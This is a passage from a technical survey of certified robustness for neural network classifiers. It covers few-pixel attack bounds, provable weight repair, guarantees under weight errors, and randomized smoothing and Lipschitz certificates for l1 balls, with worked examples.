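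The box and the stretched ball are both convex and contain every t-pixel change, so their intersection contains the hull. For the other direction, we only need to show that every vertex of the intersection changes at most t pixels. Suppose a point of the intersection has a pixel whose fraction is strictly between 0 and 1.

- If the fractions add up to less than t, we can move that pixel slightly both ways and stay in the set.
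- If they add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also have a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, because t is a whole number. We can then increase one fraction and reduce the other by the same small amount, or do the reverse.

Either way, the point is the average of two other points in the set, so it is not a vertex. Therefore, every fraction at a vertex is 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1.

The few-pixel bound is therefore a special case of the greedy rule, with a radius of t, a room of 1 for every pixel, and |ck|rk in place of |ck|. If every pixel of a greyscale image is exactly 0 or 1, the fractions are ordinary distances, and the hull is the intersection of the box and the l1 ball of radius t. A given linear function then has the same minimum under a t-pixel attack as under an l1 attack of radius t.

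### Nearly equal volumes, different bounds

A verifier that uses the stretched ball without the box computes a fall of t times the largest contribution because, without the box, the attacker could push the best pixel t times as far as its room allows. The table gives the largest fall in the example.

| Pixels changed | Exact | Stretched ball alone | Box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
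| 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The stretched ball is a poor substitute for the hull, even though the two have almost the same volume in high dimensions. With t = 2, the stretched ball reaches twice as far along each axis as the box allows, and a linear function has its minimum over the ball at the end of one of the tips that stick out, however little volume the tip has. The two tips along one axis would together form a half-size copy of the stretched ball. Halving a shape's width in every direction divides its volume by 2^d in d dimensions, so the tips along all d axes make up d/2^d of the ball's volume. This is 3/8 for three pixels, about 0.00002 for 20 pixels and less than 10^-230 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

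Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen saw the same effect in networks. They let attacks change up to t pixels within random sets of up to 200 pixels and tried to prove robustness with each bound. For t above 4, they proved robustness more often even with the box than with the stretched ball, although the box's volume is far larger when the sets are large. The exact bound never did worse than the box and often did better.

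### Faster proofs for few-pixel attacks

Even the exact bound is seldom enough to prove robustness when an attacker can choose from all the pixels, because the relaxation of the ReLUs is still loose. On one fully connected MNIST network, bound propagation proved robustness to single-pixel attacks for 94 of the 97 robust images. But it did so for none of 94 on the largest MNIST network, and for none on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

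Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore built the bound into CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. CoVerD chooses sets of pixels so that any t pixels lie together in at least one set. It then tries to prove robustness for each set by bound propagation, and splits a set into smaller ones if the proof fails. The original version let all the pixels in a set change at once. The new version lets only t of them change, so it can prove robustness for larger sets and needs fewer sets.

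They tested both versions on eight networks, using for each network the largest t from CoVerD's earlier evaluation, which ranged from 3 to 6. They took the first ten test images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and ran each version with three random seeds on eight GPUs, with a limit of five hours per image. On robust images, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The published running times for the only CIFAR-10 network give a ratio of about 1.4.

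These ratios exclude images on which the original version timed out with all three seeds, so they understate the improvement. The network with the ratio of 7.07 had three such images, and the new version finished each in 72 to 148 minutes. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

A verifier can also save time by reusing parts of earlier proofs. It can store a box of hidden-layer values already proved safe, and stop early whenever the values for a new set of pixels fall inside that box. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the benefit varies widely between networks. If different pixel sets leave different ReLUs undecided, a box that covers many sets must leave all those ReLUs undecided, and the resulting bounds are often too loose for a proof. Their tool, FastCert,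 estimates in advance whether reuse will help and in which layers. On few-pixel problems, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of reuse.

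## Guarantee the margin when the weights change

All the certificates so far cover many inputs but only one set of weights. Weights can change through deliberate repair or through small errors, and each case needs a different guarantee. A repair corrects known mistakes, and the task is to find one set of weights that gives a positive margin at every input in a given set. Errors come from rounding the weights to fewer digits or from memory faults, and the margin must stay positive for every possible error at every input.

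### Repair the example network exactly

Zhao and Kronqvist's constraint is a tool for repair. On the example network with 2.3 subtracted from its margin, one round of it left the point (0.95, 0) misclassified. An exact repair takes no more work here. On the l1 ball of radius 0.05 around (1, 0), the margin is a(2x1 + x2) − 2.3, where a is the adjustable output weight. Changing a does not switch either ReLU, so for every value of a the margin is linear in x on the ball and has its lowest value at a vertex. Requiring a margin of at least 0 at the four vertices gives four constraints:

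| Vertex | Constraint |
|---|---|
| (0.95, 0) | 1.9a ≥ 2.3 |
| (1.05, 0) | 2.1a ≥ 2.3 |
| (1, 0.05) | 2.05a ≥ 2.3 |
| (1, −0.05) | 1.95a ≥ 2.3 |

The strictest one requires a to be at least 2.3/1.9, or about 1.2105. This value guarantees a nonnegative margin over the whole ball, and any larger a makes the margin strictly positive there. Repeated rounds of Zhao and Kronqvist's method only approach this number.

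### Separate the ReLU states from the values

Weights that come before a ReLU are harder to repair because they also determine where the ReLU switches. If 2x2 − 1 becomes 3x2 − 1, the rival's score gets steeper and its kink moves from x2 = 1/2 to x2 = 1/3. The output at a fixed input is therefore not linear in these weights, and repairing even a single layer is NP-hard.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this problem with a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. The activation copy keeps the original weights, and a repair changes only the value copy. For each input, the program first runs the activation copy and records which ReLUs are on. It then runs the value copy on the same input, where each ReLU passes on its value if it was recorded as on and outputs zero otherwise. The two copies start out identical, so before any repair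 the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

The recorded states do not depend on the value weights, so a repair leaves every linear region where it was. At a fixed input, the value copy is just a series of matrix multiplications with some entries set to zero in between. Its output is therefore exactly linear in the weights of any one layer, and a first-order expansion in those weights has no error. (Changing two layers at once would multiply the two changes together.)

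To repair a whole polytope, the method cuts it along the boundaries of the linear regions. Inside each piece the network is linear in the input, whatever the value weights are, so meeting the specification at the vertices of the pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, guarantees it throughout the polytope. A linear program then finds the smallest change to the chosen layer's value weights, measured in the l1 or l-infinity norm. If the linear program has no solution, no change to those weights can meet the specification.

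The method also works with smooth activations such as tanh, but only for a finite list of inputs. The value copy replaces each activation function with its tangent at the point that the activation copy recorded. The output is then linear in the weights but not in the input, so checking the key points no longer covers a whole polytope.

### A repair in one dimension

Sotoudeh and Thakur's example network has one input, x. For x ≥ 0 it computes −relu(x) + relu(x − 1), which falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at −1. The specification requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, and the network violates this when x is above 0.8.

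The kink at x = 1 splits the interval into the pieces [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. The key points are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, with 1 listed once for each piece. Let p be the change in the weight inside relu(x), and let q and r be the changes in the weight and bias inside relu(x − 1).

| Key point | Output after the repair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5p |
| 1, as the end of [0.5, 1] | −1 − p |
| 1, as the start of [1, 1.5] | −1 − p + q + r |
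| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r |

At 0.5, the upper limit of −0.4 requires p ≥ −0.2. At the end of the left piece, the lower limit of −0.8 requires p ≤ −0.2. So p has to be −0.2, and q and r can stay at zero. The repaired output goes from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.7 at x = 1.5, which meets the specification everywhere in between. (The paper leaves q + r out of the constraint at the start of the right piece. This is harmless here, but with other specifications it could let an invalid repair through.)

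The two outputs at x = 1 differ by q + r, so a decoupled network can jump where a ReLU switches. This happens in another of the paper's examples, which only requires the output to be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest repair that meets these requirements has p = 0.6 and q = 1.133, and its output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1. Constraints on both sides of a jump keep a polytope repair valid, but no ordinary ReLU network can compute a function with such a jump, and Lipschitz bounds do not apply to the function.

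### The number of key points

The expected number of linear regions in an n-dimensional polytope grows roughly as the number of ReLUs to the power n. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the regions only in one or two dimensions. Computing them for a typical l1 ball around an image is therefore infeasible.

A ball inside one linear region is an exception, because its only key points are its vertices. For an MNIST image, the ball has 1,568 vertices, so with nine rival classes the linear program has 14,112 constraints. But Lee and colleagues found a median region radius of 0.0053, so such balls would probably be tiny for an ordinary MNIST network.

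### Repairs of three networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur first repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on a finite list of 752 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Before the repair, it was 18.6% accurate on these photographs and 93.6% accurate on ordinary images from nine classes. The repair corrected all 752 in eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning with gradient descent also corrected all 752, but it took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13.4 to 15.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the repair, because 5.3 is the result for the best of the seven layers where a repair succeeded.

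In the MNIST experiment, each specification was the line from a clean image to a foggy version of it, and all of the infinitely many images on the line had to keep the correct class. 100 lines produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on both, gaining 60 points on foggy images and losing 3.2 on clean ones, but it doesn't guarantee the correct class for every image on the lines. With a higher learning rate and the same 100 lines, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean images by 31.4 points.

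The remaining network, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, has five inputs and violates a known safety property. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations elsewhere and broke none of 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly. But the proof covers only the slices, and the network still violates the property on the other 290 inputs.

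### Use duality to avoid listing vertices

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network. The patch adds a linear function c · x + e to the output on the linear region that contains the mistake. It quickly drops to zero outside that region, so most other inputs keep their old outputs.

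The program must find c and e for which the patched output meets the specification throughout the region. Constraints at the vertices would ensure this, but a region defined by inequalities Ax ≤ b can have exponentially many vertices, so Fu and Li use the dual instead. For a fixed c, the largest value of c · x on the region equals the smallest value of b · p over all lists p of non-negative numbers with Aᵀp = c. Finding one such p with b · p ≤ H therefore guarantees that c · x stays at or below H. Both c and p appear linearly in these conditions, so a single linear program can solve for them together.

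For an l1 ball, this gives the vertex formula in a form suited to linear programming. Suppose the function's value h0 at the centre and its coefficients ck all depend linearly on the weights being repaired. The condition h0 − ε · max |ck| ≥ 0 holds exactly when some number t satisfies

−t ≤ ck ≤ t for every k, and h0 − εt ≥ 0.

For an l-infinity ball, each coordinate needs its own tk, and the last condition becomes h0 − ε(t1 + … + td) ≥ 0. Duality helps much more here, because it replaces 2^d vertex constraints with 2d + 1 inequalities.

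Fu and Li compared their patches with decoupled repair on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. Both methods repaired all 87 faulty regions. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with patches and to 85.6% with decoupled repair. The patches took 2.5 seconds to compute, while decoupled repair took 26 seconds, 25 of them spent listing vertices. Each patch covers only one linear region, so a ball that crosses many regions needs many patches.

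Checking the vertices reveals an error in the paper's worked example. The network is relu(x1 + 2x2 − 1) + relu(2x1 − x2) on the unit square, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. In the region where both ReLUs are on, the output is 3x1 + x2 − 1, which reaches 3 at the vertex (1, 1). The paper's patch, −x1/2 − x2/2, lowers this to 2 but also lowers the output at another vertex, (0.2, 0.4), from 0 to −0.3. The patch 1/2 − x1/2 − x2 keeps the output between 0 and 2 at all four vertices and has the same largest absolute value as the paper's.

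### Keep the original architecture

Repairing an ordinary network only at the vertices can fail, because the network may not be linear between them. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input, x, where the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. After a repair at the two endpoints, the output is 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but 0.532 at x = 2, where a ReLU switches.

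Their method first makes the network linear on the polytope. It picks a reference point, records which ReLUs are on there, and requires every ReLU to keep the same state at all the vertices. In effect, this turns Lee and colleagues' vertex test into a constraint on the weights. To keep the problem linear, each step changes the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and later ones. In the example, the first step moves the kink from x = 2 to x = 3, the edge of the interval, so a repair at the two endpoints then covers every point between them.

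The architecture-preserving method suits l1 balls because its program needs only the ball's 2d vertices, not a list of linear regions. At radius 0.6 in the two-input example, the decoupled method would cut the ball along the line x2 = 1/2 and get eight key points. The architecture-preserving method could instead lower the bias of the rival's ReLU from −1 to −1.2, which turns that ReLU off throughout the ball and leaves four vertices to check. However, making the network linear on a large ball may change it far more than the specification requires.

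*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) uses bound propagation with some of the weights as variables, so it doesn't need to list vertices or make the network linear. Suppose an input x lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its weight w is unknown. The product wx is at least the smaller of 1.9w and 2.1w, so for any w, a number v with v ≤ 1.9w and v ≤ 2.1w is a lower bound on wx. Both conditions are linear in w. In the repair of the example network at radius 0.05, the first ReLU's output has this range, and the method again gives a ≥ 2.3/1.9. For a first-layer weight vector and an l1 ball, the variable t from the dual serves the same purpose as v.

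In later layers, the ranges depend on the edited weights, and multiplying them by another variable weight would make the problem nonlinear, so the method edits only the biases there. It also relaxes the ReLUs, so it can miss a repair that exists. Still, it solved all 423 single-property repair problems taken from the 2022 verification competition, each within 45 seconds. Two baselines that combined fine-tuning with a verifier solved 185 and 117, given ten minutes per problem. Tao and Thakur also note that the 2023 paper showed Fu and Li's method to be unsound and incomplete, contrary to the title of Fu and Li's paper.

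Other work extends repair to new architectures and specifications. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur correct a transformer's predictions on a finite set of images without changing its architecture. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) enforce limits on a network's gradients and test the method on image classifiers and on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. An edit that limited the margin's input gradient over a whole l1 ball would give the Lipschitz constant for a certificate.

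*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) requires a yes-or-no classifier to treat similar people alike. It groups a given person into a set with everyone who differs from them only in attributes such as gender or age, and optionally in small changes to other attributes. Gradient descent first narrows the range of last-hidden-layer outputs over each set, using bounds from auto_LiRPA. A mixed-integer program then changes the last layer so that everyone in a set gets the same decision.

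That program uses bounds that are linear in the inputs to avoid larger changes than necessary. In the paper's example, two hidden values, x1 + 6x2 and x1 − 6x2, can each reach 14, but no input brings both to 14 at once. Separate ranges for the two values would ignore this. Duality again removes the search over inputs. The guarantee covers only the sets used in the repair, but on the full datasets the repairs eliminated an average of 96% of the measured unfairness, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

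### When both the inputs and the weights are uncertain

Rounding the weights can break a repair that only just meets its constraints. If the example's repaired weight of 1.2105 is stored as 1.21, the margin at (0.95, 0) is 1.9 × 1.21 − 2.3 = −0.001. To tolerate errors of up to 0.01 in the weight, the repair would need a weight of at least 1.2205.

More generally, let the input change v range over one polytope and the weight error u over another. Suppose the margin g(v, u) is affine in v for every fixed u, and affine in u for every fixed v. Then g reaches its minimum at a pair of vertices, one from each polytope. This is because, for any pair (v, u), some vertex v′ gives g(v′, u) ≤ g(v, u). With v′ fixed, some vertex u′ gives g(v′, u′) ≤ g(v′, u), so g(v′, u′) ≤ g(v, u).

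The result applies to the original example network, without the 2.3 subtracted, at input radius 0.4 when its output weights, 1 and 4, may each be wrong by up to 0.1. This is because no ReLU switches inside the ball and the output weights do not affect the ReLU states. At a fixed input, the weight errors can lower the margin by at most 0.1 times the sum of the ReLU outputs.

| Input vertex | Margin with exact weights | Largest loss from weight errors | Lowest margin |
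|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| (1.4, 0) | 2.8 | 0.28 | 2.52 |
| (1, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.24 | 2.16 |
| (1, −0.4) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

The exact minimum is 1.08. A first-order calculation at the centre subtracts a penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the inputs and another of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the weights, which gives 2 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.0. This is too low by the mixed term, (−0.4 × 2) × (−0.1) = 0.08. The worst input lowers the ReLU's output, so an error in the weight that multiplies this output lowers the network's output by less.

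The mixed term can also make the separate penalties unsafe. Suppose the correct class's score is relu(x1 + 2x2), with exact output weights but errors of up to 0.1 in the weights 1 and 2. At radius 0.4 around the centre (1, 0), the penalties give a margin of 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. They include nothing for the error in the weight on x2, because x2 is zero at the centre. But at the vertex (1, −0.4) with weights 0.9 and 2.1, the margin is 0.9 − 0.84 = 0.06. If a constant of −0.08 were added to the margin, the penalties would give 0.02, but the true minimum would be −0.02.

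For an l1 ball of inputs, finding the best pair of vertices is fast even when the weight errors fill a box with exponentially many vertices. The program visits each of the 2d input vertices and subtracts the error limit times the sum of the absolute values of the weight gradient's entries. If the inputs also fill a box, the problem includes computing an infinity-to-1 matrix norm, which is NP-hard.

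If several layers have errors and every ReLU keeps its state for all permitted inputs and weights, the margin is linear in each layer's weights separately. By the same argument, its minimum then occurs at a combination of vertices, one for the input and one for each layer. Searching these combinations can be hard.

### Bounds from layer norms

*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the joint effect of input and weight changes, even when ReLUs change state. Each input coordinate can change by at most εx and each weight by at most εw. The paper's introductory case is a four-layer network with errors in the second layer's weights.

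The weight errors alone change each second-layer input by at most εw times the l1 norm of the first layer's outputs. The input change alters each first-layer output by at most εx times the largest row sum of absolute weights in that layer. The second layer can multiply this by its largest row sum, which the errors may have increased by d·εw if each row has d weights. Each later layer multiplies the sum of these two effects by at most its largest row sum, and the output layer multiplies it by at most the l1 norm of the difference between the two classes' output weights. The term containing εx·d·εw bounds the combined effect of the input change and the weight errors, assuming the worst possible sign.

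The bound holds for all permitted changes, but multiplying norms makes it loose. On the example network with exact weights and an l-infinity radius of 0.4, the largest row sum in the first layer is 3 and the difference in output weights has an l1 norm of 5. The bound is 2 − 0.4 × 3 × 5 = −4, while the true lowest margin is 0.8.

Tsai and colleagues use the bound mainly as a training penalty. They trained small MNIST networks in several ways, then jointly attacked the inputs and weights using 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Networks trained adversarially on inputs alone were about as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinarily trained networks, or more vulnerable. Networks trained with the penalty were more robust to the joint attack.

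The companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), covers weight errors alone. Errors in the last layer's weights reduce the margin by at most 2εw times the l1 norm of the last hidden layer's outputs, with a factor of 2 because both classes' weights can be wrong. The example network has no connection from the first ReLU to the rival's score, which is equivalent to a weight of zero. If that weight could also be wrong by 0.1, the exact joint minimum at input radius 0.4 would fall from 1.08 to 1.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.96.

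### The smallest weight change that alters a prediction

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) study the smallest weight change that produces a given change in a network's output. For one input and one layer, they show that the Euclidean norm of this weight change is exactly the distance the layer's output has to move, divided by the length of the layer's input vector. The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible. For ReLUs, which are not, the approach gives only an upper bound.

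In the example network at (1, 0), the ReLU outputs are (2, 0) and the class scores are 2 and 0. The nearest tie is (1, 1), at a distance of √2 from these scores. The last layer's weights therefore have to change by at least √2/2, or about 0.71, to produce a tie. The smallest such change lowers the correct class's weight on the first ReLU from 1 to 0.5 and raises the rival's from 0 to 0.5. The formula is exact here because the last layer outputs the class scores directly.

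Their more general result allows changes in several layers at once. If every output vector moves by at most L per unit of weight change, measured in the l2 norm, then any change that alters the prediction has length at least the margin divided by √2·L. In the example's last layer, L is 2, which gives the same 0.71. In deeper networks this bound is less precise than the exact formula, although Evans and Tanner found the two to be of the same order.

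Both results concern fixed inputs, but for changes to the output layer, the vertex argument extends them to an l1 ball inside one linear region. The margin is still linear on the ball after any such change, so a change that causes a mistake anywhere in the ball also causes one at a vertex. The smallest harmful change for the whole ball is therefore the smallest one at any vertex. In the example, at radius 0.4, the smallest harmful change is 0.71 at all four vertices and at the centre, because the rival's ReLU is off throughout the ball and moving the input scales the margin and the length of the hidden vector by the same factor. Any change to the output weights smaller than 0.71 leaves the whole ball correctly classified.

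## Choose between linear bounds and other l1 certificates

Linear relaxations certify only small l1 radii for networks that were not trained for certification. Even the relaxation at the ball's vertices left more than half of the MNIST images undecided at radius 0.35. Two other approaches avoid relaxing the ReLUs. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a vote over noisy copies of the input, and a Lipschitz-limited network is designed to limit how fast its output can change with the input. Both give proofs, but for a different classifier from the one an engineer would otherwise have trained.

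### A vote over noisy copies

The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and predicts the class with the most votes. Let pA be the winner's share and pB the runner-up's. With uniform noise, each coordinate changes independently by an amount between −λ and λ, so the copies of x fill a cube of side 2λ around x. Changing the input to x + v shifts the cube by v, which leaves at most a fraction ‖v‖₁/(2λ) of the first cube outside the second. Where the cubes overlap, both inputs produce the same copies equally often, so no class's share can change by more than this fraction.

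In the worst case, the winner's share falls by this amount and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The prediction therefore cannot change at any l1 radius below λ(pA − pB). If we know only pA, we can assume that all the other votes go to the runner-up, which gives a radius of 2λ(pA − 1/2).

In the example network at (1, 0), noise with λ = 1 fills the square where x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1. The margin is positive on 6/7 of this square, so the certified radius is 2(6/7 − 1/2) = 5/7, or about 0.714. (That 6/7 is also the original network's robust radius is a coincidence.)

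Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−(|z1| + … + |zd|)/b). Shifting the input by v changes this density by a factor of at most exp(r/b), where r is the l1 norm of v. The losing classes start with a share of 1 − pA, and the winner keeps its majority as long as exp(r/b)(1 − pA) stays below 1/2. The certified radius is therefore

b · ln(1/(2(1 − pA))).

For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the uniform parameter λ is about 1.73 and the Laplace parameter b is about 0.71. A 90% vote then certifies a radius of 1.39 with uniform noise and 1.14 with Laplace noise. A 99% vote certifies 1.70 with uniform noise and 2.77 with Laplace noise, because the uniform radius cannot exceed λ, while the Laplace radius keeps growing as the vote approaches 100%.

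*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) still used Laplace noise as its l1 baseline, while *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) obtained the best l1 results of its time with uniform noise. The second paper also proves a limit on methods that use only the vote shares. The largest radius at which they can certify useful accuracy shrinks like 1/√d for l-infinity, where d is the input dimension, but does not shrink with d for l1 or l2. Smoothing is therefore better suited to l1 than to l-infinity, the norm that most verifiers target.

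### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute a large network's vote shares exactly, so the usual procedure draws a few dozen noisy copies of the image to guess the winner, then about 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence bound on its share. At the usual setting, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The procedure cannot certify an image if the winner has half the votes or fewer.

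*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends on the model only through these shares, so it applies to a classifier of any architecture. But as *Position* (2025) explains, smoothing certifies the vote, which is a new classifier built from the model. Anyone who certifies the vote and then deploys the original network has no guarantee for that network.

The original network must also classify noisy images accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that uniform smoothing at an l1 radius of 0.5 certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the network was trained on noisy images and 10.2% when it wasn't. On ImageNet, the figures were 53.6% and 5.7%. At radius 3, smoothing with noisy training certified 29.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.8% of ImageNet images.

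Floating-point rounding is another risk for randomized smoothing, as it is for other verifiers. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voracek and Hein (2023) show how to exploit it to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. They also give a sound version of randomized smoothing that takes essentially the same time as the standard one on images with a fixed number of brightness levels.

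### Replace the noise with a short list of cases

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, remove the chance of error by counting every vote. This would be hopeless with ordinary uniform noise, because the number of possible noise vectors grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They instead pick a threshold for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, and cut the range from 0 to 1 at that threshold. The network sees only the midpoint of the piece that contains the pixel's value. A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.5, 0.6 if the threshold is 0.2, and 0.5 if the threshold is above 1. (This is for λ of at least 0.5. With a smaller λ, the method cuts the range in more places.)

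Two images give the network the same input unless some pixel's threshold falls between their values for that pixel. For pixel k, this happens with probability |vk|/(2λ). The probability that it happens for at least one pixel is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the certified radius is the same as for uniform noise.

The sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single random number and add a fixed offset for each pixel, wrapping around at 2λ. Pixel values in ordinary image files are multiples of 1/255, so there are only 2λ × 255 distinct cases. The program runs them all to get the exact shares. The certificate holds with certainty, but only against images that use the same brightness levels.

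The offsets matter because, if every pixel had the same threshold, a large λ would usually put it above 1 and turn the whole image grey. With λ = 6, this would happen in 11 out of 12 cases.

Sharing the random number across coordinates does not work with additive noise. Suppose a classifier votes for a class whenever the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both coordinates leaves their difference unchanged, so the classifier votes for the class on every noisy copy of (0.8, 0.2) and on no noisy copy of (0.6, 0.4). The fraction of votes for the class therefore falls from 1 to 0 between two inputs that are only 0.4 apart in the l1 norm.

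In 2021, Levine and Feizi compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under matching conditions. The table gives the percentage of images certified at each radius. Each figure is the best over 15 noise levels and two training procedures, so no single network achieves every figure in a column.

| l1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | Deterministic thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
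| 2 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 38.6 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 36.5 |

At the highest noise level, the deterministic method needs about 3,100 runs of the network. It took 0.41 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 samples. Accuracy on clean images is lower at larger radii. The network used for the deterministic result at radius 0.5 classified 81.5% of clean images correctly, and the one used at radius 4 classified 55.0% correctly.

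Exact counting explains most of the gain at moderate noise levels. At high levels, the thresholds also make the network's task easier. Additive noise with λ = 6 produces values between −5 and 6 that could come from any pixel value, and the network has to learn to ignore them all. With thresholds, the only such value is 0.5.

### Use the pixel range in the vote

For uniform noise, the worst l1 change is again a vertex of the ball. The overlap of the two cubes is the product of the factors 1 − |vk|/(2λ), and for a given l1 norm this product is smallest when the whole change is in one coordinate. At an l1 radius of 4, however, that means changing one pixel by 4, which does not produce a valid image.

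Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derive larger l1 certificates by requiring adversarial images to lie in the pixel range, without changing the classifier or the noise. The overlap product shows how such a gain can arise. Its logarithm is concave in the absolute changes, so if no pixel can change by more than 1, an attacker with a radius of 4 does best to change four pixels by 1 each. With λ = 6, the part of each cube outside the other is then 1 − (11/12)⁴, or 29.4%, of its volume, compared with 33.3% when one pixel can change by 4. For a 90% vote, this raises the certified radius from 4.8 to about 5.9.

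This calculation requires independent noise, which the deterministic method does not use, so a user has to choose between exact counting and this use of the pixel range.

The noise can also differ between pixels, as in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025). If pixel k has uniform noise of width 2λk, the overlap argument shows that any share can change by at most the sum of |vk|/(2λk). The certified set is a stretched l1 ball, longer in the directions with more noise. The radius of the largest ordinary l1 ball inside it depends on the smallest λk, so varying the noise between pixels helps only if the stretched shape is of interest.

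### A linearised vote is an estimate

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the noisy runs. Their method replaces every layer except the last with its tangent at the clean input, calculates how the noise would spread the class scores, and approximates the resulting class probabilities with a standard distribution. It then draws samples from that distribution, which takes almost no time, and puts the top class's share into the usual radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing, and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 123.5.

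The confidence bound covers sampling error but not the error from using the tangent. The theorem on the approximation starts from the linearised scores, so it does not cover that error either. The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise and the l2 norm. The l1 figures for CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, from 86.1% at radius 0.5 to 81.0% at radius 3, are therefore estimates and not certified accuracies.

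Their own baseline suggests that the estimates are far too high. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a network trained without noise, the real vote was confidently correct on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the linearised version gave 85.4%. The tangent at a clean image evidently misses most of the damage the noise does.

The example network shows the same error on a small scale. Its tangent, 2x1 + x2, is positive on 15/16 of the noise square, which would give a radius of 0.875. But at (1, 0.86), which is inside that radius, the rival wins the real vote with 50.1%.

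### Networks with limited steepness

A smoothed classifier is safe because its vote shares cannot change faster than 1/(2λ). A Lipschitz-limited network has such a limit on its scores from the start, so it needs no vote. Suppose the l1 norm of the change in the scores is at most L times the l1 norm of the input change. The margin between two classes depends on two scores, and the absolute changes in these add up to at most the l1 norm of the whole change. The prediction is therefore safe at every radius below

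(smallest margin)/L.

This is the l1 case of a theorem by Brau and colleagues. The theorem's general formula also divides by 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent. This factor is √2 for l2 and 1 for l1. The certificate takes one run of the network and holds with certainty.

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its 1-to-1 norm, or largest absolute column sum, and the product of the layers' constants is a valid L. The first layer of the example network has columns (2, 0) and (1, 2), so its constant is 3. The output layer multiplies the second ReLU by 4, so its constant is 4. With L = 12, the certified radius is 2/12, or about 0.17, while the true radius is 0.857.

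This bound is useful only if the network is trained for it. A designer can rescale each layer so that no column sum exceeds 1, which gives L = 1, and add a penalty whenever the margin is below the target radius. Without the penalty, the certified radii would be valid but close to zero.

Most constructions that Brau and colleagues review limit the l2 norm instead, usually by keeping weight matrices orthogonal. The resulting certificates also hold for l1 at the same radius, but they don't take advantage of the l1 ball's smaller size. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

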